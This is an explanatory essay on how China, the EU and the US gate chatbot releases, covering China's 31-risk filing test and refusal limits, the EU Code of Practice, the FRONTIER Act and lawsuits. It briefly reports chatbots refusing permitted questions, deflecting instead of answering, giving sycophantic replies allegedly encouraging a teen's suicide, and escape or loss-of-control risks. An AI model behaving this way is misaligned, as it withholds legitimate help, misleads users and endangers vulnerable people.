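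Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. It covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could influence what many people think or help them act together. Companies and universities can develop models and use them internally without filing, as long as they don't offer them to the mainland public.

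Services without official permission were already at risk under earlier rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a law firm's guide (解 and 赵, 2023), reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023 and told developers they lacked the permits to operate in China.

### How a company files

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the procedure:

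1. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
2. It assesses its own model and writes a report.
3. It submits the report with its service agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters switched on and some with them off.
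4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it isn't satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits them again.
5. The national office reviews everything again. If it approves, the company gets a filing number to display. If not, the company has to file again.

An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter registration with the local office and needs no security assessment report.

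Specialists have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments, while the policy researcher Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through the process. They described repeated rounds of testing and retraining, and Bit Wise concluded that regulators could keep a model offline. The lawyers' accounts conflicted on some points, including whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded the documents.

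One lawyer said that a company couldn't really fail the test, because it could always adjust its model and try again. But if a company's competitors are already open to the public, months of retesting could do much the same damage as a rejection. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how often it rejects a model.

### The 31 risks

The detailed test first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) made it a national standard from 1 November 2025 and kept the main figures. Some of the companies that take the test helped write it. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft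 both versions, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

Both versions list the same 31 risks:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
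| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy |
| Failures in services with higher safety requirements | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers from a medical service |

The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer.

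The permitted questions are deliberately close to forbidden content. They must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every question about China.

### A model that fails for refusing too much

Suppose a company has trained its chatbot to avoid risky answers, and the chatbot refuses almost any question that mentions Uyghurs or Tibetans, including one about traditional Uyghur music. The table compares hypothetical test results for this chatbot with the limits in the 2025 standard.

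| What the test measures | Smallest sample | Limit | The cautious chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 970, or 97% | Pass |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | 300 questions | At least 95% | 297, or 99% | Pass |
| Refusals of permitted questions | 300 questions | At most 5% | 24, or 8% | Fail |

The chatbot may refuse only 15 of the 300 permitted questions, so the company must get it to answer at least nine more. The company can loosen the chatbot somewhat, because it could answer 12 more of the forbidden questions and still refuse 95% of them.

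Without the cap on refusals, a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. The cap requires the company to provide a minimum benefit by answering some questions. xAI's 2025 framework set a similar 5% limit on answers to restricted queries but had no cap on over-refusal. The Chinese test still doesn't weigh benefits against harms, since an excellent answer counts no more than a dull one and a very useful model gets no extra allowance for harmful answers.

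The standard doesn't define refusal. If someone asks about a famine and the chatbot replies with two sentences about modern farming, a tester might count that as an answer.

It is also unclear how strictly officials apply these limits. In the 2025 standard, the 90% minimum is in the main text, but the two refusal percentages are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. The appendix counts a model as non-compliant on output safety if it misses any of the limits. Under the 2024 document, a company that missed one could report partial compliance and explain how it would fix the problem.

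### What a pass can hide

The 90% minimum is less lax than it looks. It allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but the company chooses the questions to cover known risks, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use. The minimum also applies to the model's answers before any outer filter removes them. Guangzhou requests test accounts with and without the filters, so officials can examine both the model and what users would see.

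A more serious weakness is that the limits apply to totals. Suppose a company writes 2,000 test questions, including the minimum of 50 on ethnic hatred. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of these. If the model answers all 25 with hatred and the rest acceptably, it scores 97.5%. The same problem affects the forbidden questions. If 20 of the 500 are on ethnic hatred, the minimum, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that answers those 12 but refuses the rest scores 96%. A model could therefore pass the whole test while producing ethnic hatred every time someone asked for it.

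An official who read the answers would presumably notice. The standard could also require a pass in each category, though 25 questions would give only a rough estimate of how often the model fails.

Companies may also train their models on questions similar to those in the test. The standard encourages them to build a set of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. Tests by officials are a useful check if the questions are different, but Bit Wise found no official information on the questions officials use.

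The company must also organise a new in-house assessment after each important update. OpenAI's GPT-4o update would probably have counted as one, but it is less clear whether a few new lines in a chatbot's instructions, like those behind Grok's antisemitic posts, would count as a model update.

### Harm to people and harm to the state

xAI's framework and those of its main competitors concentrate on catastrophes, while China's test has nearly the opposite emphasis. The 2024 document specifies how many test questions a company should write about discrimination. It also tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but sets no numerical limit for any of these.

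The test covers much more than injury to a reader or a third party. Its first group of risks includes both the promotion of ethnic hatred and content that harms "the national image" or undermines "national unity and social stability". A message urging people to burn down a mosque and an essay arguing peacefully for Tibetan independence could therefore fall into the same group, and each would count as one unacceptable answer.

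This matters particularly for content that can incite conflict. Text that stirs up hostility between ethnic groups can damage social stability, and so can an accurate report of police violence if it leads people to protest. A rule against undermining stability doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an official can use it either to prevent a riot or to suppress the report.

A company must include at least 450 questions on discrimination, but only 150 in total on the three risks that most directly concern the state (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism). It can add more on any subject, however, and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected official testers to focus on content security.

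### The state's reasons and the charge of censorship

The government gave its reasons in an official Q&A, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, which is available on the Fushun city government's website. It describes generative AI as an economic opportunity that has also brought false information, privacy violations, data security threats and discrimination. The rules are meant to protect national security, the public interest and people's legal rights, and to help the industry grow. Article 3 of the Interim Measures gives development and security equal emphasis, which fits with a test that penalises useless refusals.

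Part of the case for this test is strong, because a chatbot that insults an ethnic group can reach millions of people before anyone complains, and a regulator has less reason than the developer to hurry the launch. Many of the listed risks, such as defamation and disclosure of personal information, would worry regulators almost anywhere.

One objection is that the same process enforces political censorship. The research centre CSET notes in its translation of TC260's document that some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias, are widely recognised internationally, while the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history are specific to the country's "tightly censored" internet. The objection seems right about the political categories, because their wording can cover true statements and peaceful opinions. It is much weaker against testing for ethnic hatred, which a regulator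 could do without any rule about the national image.

A government that adopted only the numerical method would still have to decide who writes the list of harms and who can challenge it. The same three scores can measure protection from abuse or obedience to a political party, depending on the test questions.

### What models from China refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events censored on social media, human rights reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The Chinese models, including Baidu's Ernie Bot and a DeepSeek model, refused substantially more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it.

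High refusal rates on these questions don't mean that the models break the 5% cap, since officials may consider many of the questions forbidden, and the cap doesn't limit refusals of forbidden questions. The inaccurate answers are a separate problem, because a false account of a protest may mislead a reader more than a refusal would.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community on requests that were identical except for their setting. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was set in China than in a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more when a request could bring people together, even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government. A model following this pattern might be more likely to refuse a request to help organise a rally praising a government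 policy than a request to help write a private complaint about it. The pattern closely matches Article 17's focus on "social mobilization".

The study couldn't separate the possible causes, so it doesn't prove that the filing test produced these refusals. The gap also appeared in open-weight models, which suggests that a filter on a Chinese website isn't the only cause. When the researchers used Chinese, the models shifted from refusing to deflecting, which a count of refusals could easily miss. The strictest models weren't the hardest to get around.

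Some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), which audited DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics, found that DeepSeek's API could return the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

Political refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, found that Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. It then compared harmless political claims with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents, and concluded that political censorship explained part of the results for two Chinese laboratories. A model that avoids a whole subject will refuse to help journalists as well as propagandists.

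### Filings and new rules in 2025 and 2026

By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing process. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, with 446 added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that the total was 1,245 by 31 October 2026 and that local offices had registered another 955 apps that use filed models. Filings averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The notice gives no test scores, so these figures show that the process can handle many services but don't measure how much harm it prevents.

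GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that the city of Beijing introduced one-on-one guidance for companies and cut the average filing time to two months. That is still a substantial delay for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

The government has started accepting filings for models that run on phones, which are harder to control than a website. Ten such services had completed the process by the end of October 2026, including seven in July. The 2025 standard requires them to check generated text against a keyword list on the phone, keep safety logs, and receive updates when the phone is online. A company can therefore correct a faulty model after release, but not on a phone that stays offline.

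Chatbots that imitate a person now face separate rules. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) describes measures announced in April that impose safety duties from a service's launch through its upgrades to its closure. The measures took effect in July, and the November notice includes one newly filed service of this kind. The 2023 rules already required providers to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on AI, but the content test does not score this. OpenAI's experience with Luna shows that a developer can measure something close to it.

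Officials also act against services after release. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The number of products is more than ten times the number of filed services, so much of the enforcement evidently concerns products that never completed the full test. The bulletin also reports that China's planning agency intends to speed up work on a national AI law.

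## European and American law on who may stop a release

In the European Union (EU) and the United States, the developer decides when to release a model and officials mostly act afterwards, whereas Chinese officials test a chatbot before the public can use it. EU law sets out how developers of the most capable models should decide on release, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a model off the market. The US has no comparable law for harmful text. Congress is considering a power to block models that threaten a catastrophe. People harmed by a chatbot's words would still have to rely mainly on lawsuits and consumer protection law.

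### How release works under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

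A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it voluntary, but also the default way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, which is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must complete four steps before putting a model on the market:

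1. Identify the systemic risks from the model.
2. Analyse each risk.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that the analysis includes working out how a risk could lead to harm and estimating its probability and severity. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the code, these criteria must include measurable thresholds, and the developer must justify them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that the developer must leave a safety margin for gaps in its tests and for people who bypass its safeguards.

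Suppose a developer decides not to release any model that changes the minds of more than 10% of people in a trial of political persuasion. Its new model changes the minds of 7%. The testers think a more skilful user could add two percentage points, so the model passes at 9%. If they also expect users to gain another two points by bypassing the safeguards, it fails at 11%. The outcome depends on the margin added to the trial result as well as on the 10% limit, which the developer chose.

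The developer sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office before release, but doesn't need the office's approval. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could take a hosted model away from European users but would have much less effect on weights people had already downloaded.

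This system depends heavily on whether the AI Office can check what developers tell it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They wrote the chapter for five to 15 developers and warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Outsiders can check some of the promises. For example, signatories must explain how and why they change their safety frameworks, but xAI didn't explain why it dropped its two limits in June 2026.

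### When toxic text counts as a systemic risk

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It roughly means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people, or of people who make very important decisions. A network of fake accounts posing as citizens to stir up hatred of a minority before an election could qualify, even if every post was polite, but one person's abusive message to a neighbour would not.

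Toxic text could also count as a threat to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. A Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists risks to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. The introduction to the AI Act gives the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as an example of a systemic risk.

However, the drafting chairs stressed that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that racist insults don't meet this test, since GPT-4chan was already writing them in 2022. Grok's antisemitic posts are a hard case because they attacked a protected group in front of a very large audience, but a much weaker model could have written them. The AI Office may be more likely to hear about such posts after they appear, because developers' reports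 of serious incidents cover harm to health and violations of fundamental rights.

The code's four steps don't include weighing risks against benefits. In principle, an unacceptably dangerous model stays off the market however useful it is, but a developer can consider the benefits when it writes its criteria. The code also encourages precise safeguards, such as those that reduce the danger from biological weapons without unduly limiting medical research.

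Some rules apply regardless of a model's risk level. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This requirement addresses the main complaint against Yannic Kilcher, whose bots posed as ordinary users of 4chan.

### The ban on nudification apps

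EU legislators themselves banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied under the AI Act since 2 December 2026. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that it followed worldwide outrage over images produced by Grok. The ban was part of amendments that took effect on 27 July and postponed many of the Act's other duties.

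The seller of an app built to undress people in photographs can't defend it by showing that customers like it or rivals offer the same thing. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendments through the European Parliament, called the measure an "outright ban" in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release and said the apps exist to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, overwhelmingly women.

The ban is less absolute for general image generators. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems that companies sell without reasonable safety measures against such images. Someone therefore has to decide what is reasonable. For example, a service that blocks 99.9% of 100,000 such requests a month will still produce 100 images.

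A similar ban on hateful text would be much harder to write, because whether a slur does harm depends far more on its context. A fake nude of a real person who didn't agree to it does harm in almost any context, and it's difficult to think of a benefit that depends on the lack of consent.

### What two American bills would let the government stop

The main federal proposal in the US is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

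The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "acceptable" as a risk-benefit test. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each:

Σ (probability × benefit) > Σ (probability × catastrophic harm)

The test weighs all of a model's benefits against only its catastrophic harms. If a chatbot drafts a million useful letters and a million racist insults, only the letters affect whether it passes.

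A model can also pass the test despite a risk that the developer could easily reduce. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 billion. A $100 million safeguard would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $5 billion. The model would pass without the safeguard, although other rules under the Act might still require it. xAI's old benefits clause had the same weakness.

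The bill handles marginal risk more strictly than many companies do. A developer can discount information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Developers therefore couldn't justify each small increase in danger by pointing to another developer's latest model.

Under a separate part of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The order could apply only to particular users or uses, so Commerce might bar the public from a model while letting hospitals keep using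 it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compare the two:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the government but need no licence |
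| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| Danger required | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same |
| Benefits | Evaluators weigh them against catastrophic risk | The court considers the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public |
| State laws | Overrides some laws on frontier models, but not laws protecting children | Similar, but also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

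Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court must consider the harm from blocking a model but need not consider the harm from leaving it available. The objection is partly unfair, since the court would consider a block only where there was a risk of disaster, but a judge weighing the two harms would still have instructions about only one of them.

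Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has since said it will rewrite the wording on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds. Hashim is mostly critical of the draft but thinks it handles companies' security and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act does.

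A reasonable argument for involving a court first is that an official could use a power to suspend models against a company the government dislikes. But a trial may take too long to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act seems better suited to an emergency, since an order would take effect at once and the company could challenge it afterwards. An official acting in bad faith could still do a lot of damage to a company in 45 days.

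Neither proposal is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

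### Toxic text and the First Amendment

Neither bill would have let the government stop Grok's antisemitic posts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deaths or damage must come from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in a year would probably not meet this definition, because each death would be a separate incident.

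Congress would have trouble going further, because the First Amendment protects speech from the government. It doesn't restrict companies, so OpenAI can refuse to write insults or erotica for any reason. But if a government office read a model's answers and barred the model for expressing the wrong opinions, it would be imposing a prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anyone hears it. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

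The government can overcome the presumption only under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that the censor must act quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. American law also has no general exception for hateful speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the words are meant to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. Courts would almost certainly strike down an American version of China's test, which a model could fail by promoting ethnic hatred.

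Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. One argument against is that a program has no opinions to express. Arguments in favor are that people have a right to receive information and that developers make many choices about what their models will write. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The case concerned a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot from Character Technologies. The companies being sued agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had considered the question.

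Courts might block even a duty to publish test results. California required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, and in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, which had challenged the law. A rule about how developers test their products, or about what a chatbot must do when a child mentions suicide, would probably have a better chance of surviving a challenge than one about which opinions a model may express.

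### Lawsuits over deaths

People harmed by a chatbot can still sue after its release. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google.

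OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal response in November 2025, it blamed misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It had earlier acknowledged that the GPT-4o launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners on safety.

Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. None of the complaints establishes that ChatGPT caused a death. Causation is particularly hard to prove in a suicide, because the person may have been in serious distress before using the chatbot.

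If such a case reaches a jury, the jurors may have to carry out their own risk-benefit review. Under one California test for defective design, set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. A developer may argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, not a product.

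A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, such as test results and staff warnings. These documents would show whether the company rushed testing, and outsiders rarely see them before a release.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand information without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children before and after release.

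In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic while investigating possible consumer protection violations. Lau and colleagues report that the agency wanted documents about recent security incidents, safeguards, marketing, and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be comparing what the companies promised with what they did. It has not announced any finding against either company in this investigation.

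This kind of inquiry avoids some of the free-speech problem, because the government can punish a false claim about a product's safety without deciding which opinions the product may express. But it gives little protection against a company that makes no promises, since a developer that openly advertised a rude and offensive chatbot would not be deceiving anyone.

### Reviewing before release or paying afterwards

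The threat of a lawsuit encourages a company to prevent harm only to the extent that it expects to pay for it. If a release would do harm worth H, and the company expects to pay for a share q of it, a company that cared only about money would spend up to:

q × H

If a release would do $100 million of harm through a few serious injuries, and the company expects to pay for 30% of it, the company has reason to spend up to $30 million on prevention. If the same $100 million consists of ten million insults that each do $10 of harm, hardly anyone will sue, and the company has almost no financial reason to prevent them. Liability is therefore much better at discouraging dangerous advice than everyday abuse. It also does little to deter a hobbyist who publishes a model's weights anonymously or has no money to pay damages.

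Liability is slow, too. Thousands of plaintiffs have sued social media companies over harm to children since 2022, but Meta did not agree to settle with 52 attorneys general until 26 August 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but it will pay up to $17.1 billion, limit teenagers' use at night, verify ages and accept an independent auditor.

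Review before release can prevent injuries that money can't repair, but it also delays products that turn out to be fine. Suppose a regulator reviews 50 chatbot updates a year, one of which has a fault that would cause $300 million of harm. Each review delays benefits worth $10 million and has an 80% chance of catching the fault if it is there. Reviewing every update costs $500 million and prevents an expected $240 million of harm. If a quick test could narrow the list to ten updates, including the faulty one, the reviews would cost $100 million and prevent the same expected harm.

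Reviewers can also make mistakes or misuse their power, as China's political categories show. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct. This would make evaluators easier to recruit, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

The case for prior review is strongest when a release can't be undone or the developer couldn't pay for the damage. Publishing a powerful model's weights can meet both conditions. For a hosted chatbot, a good compromise might be a short test before release and full liability afterwards.

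Courts can also impose conditions on future products, as the Meta settlement does. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has gone further by trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeds, a state would gain control over OpenAI's next model without Congress passing a law.
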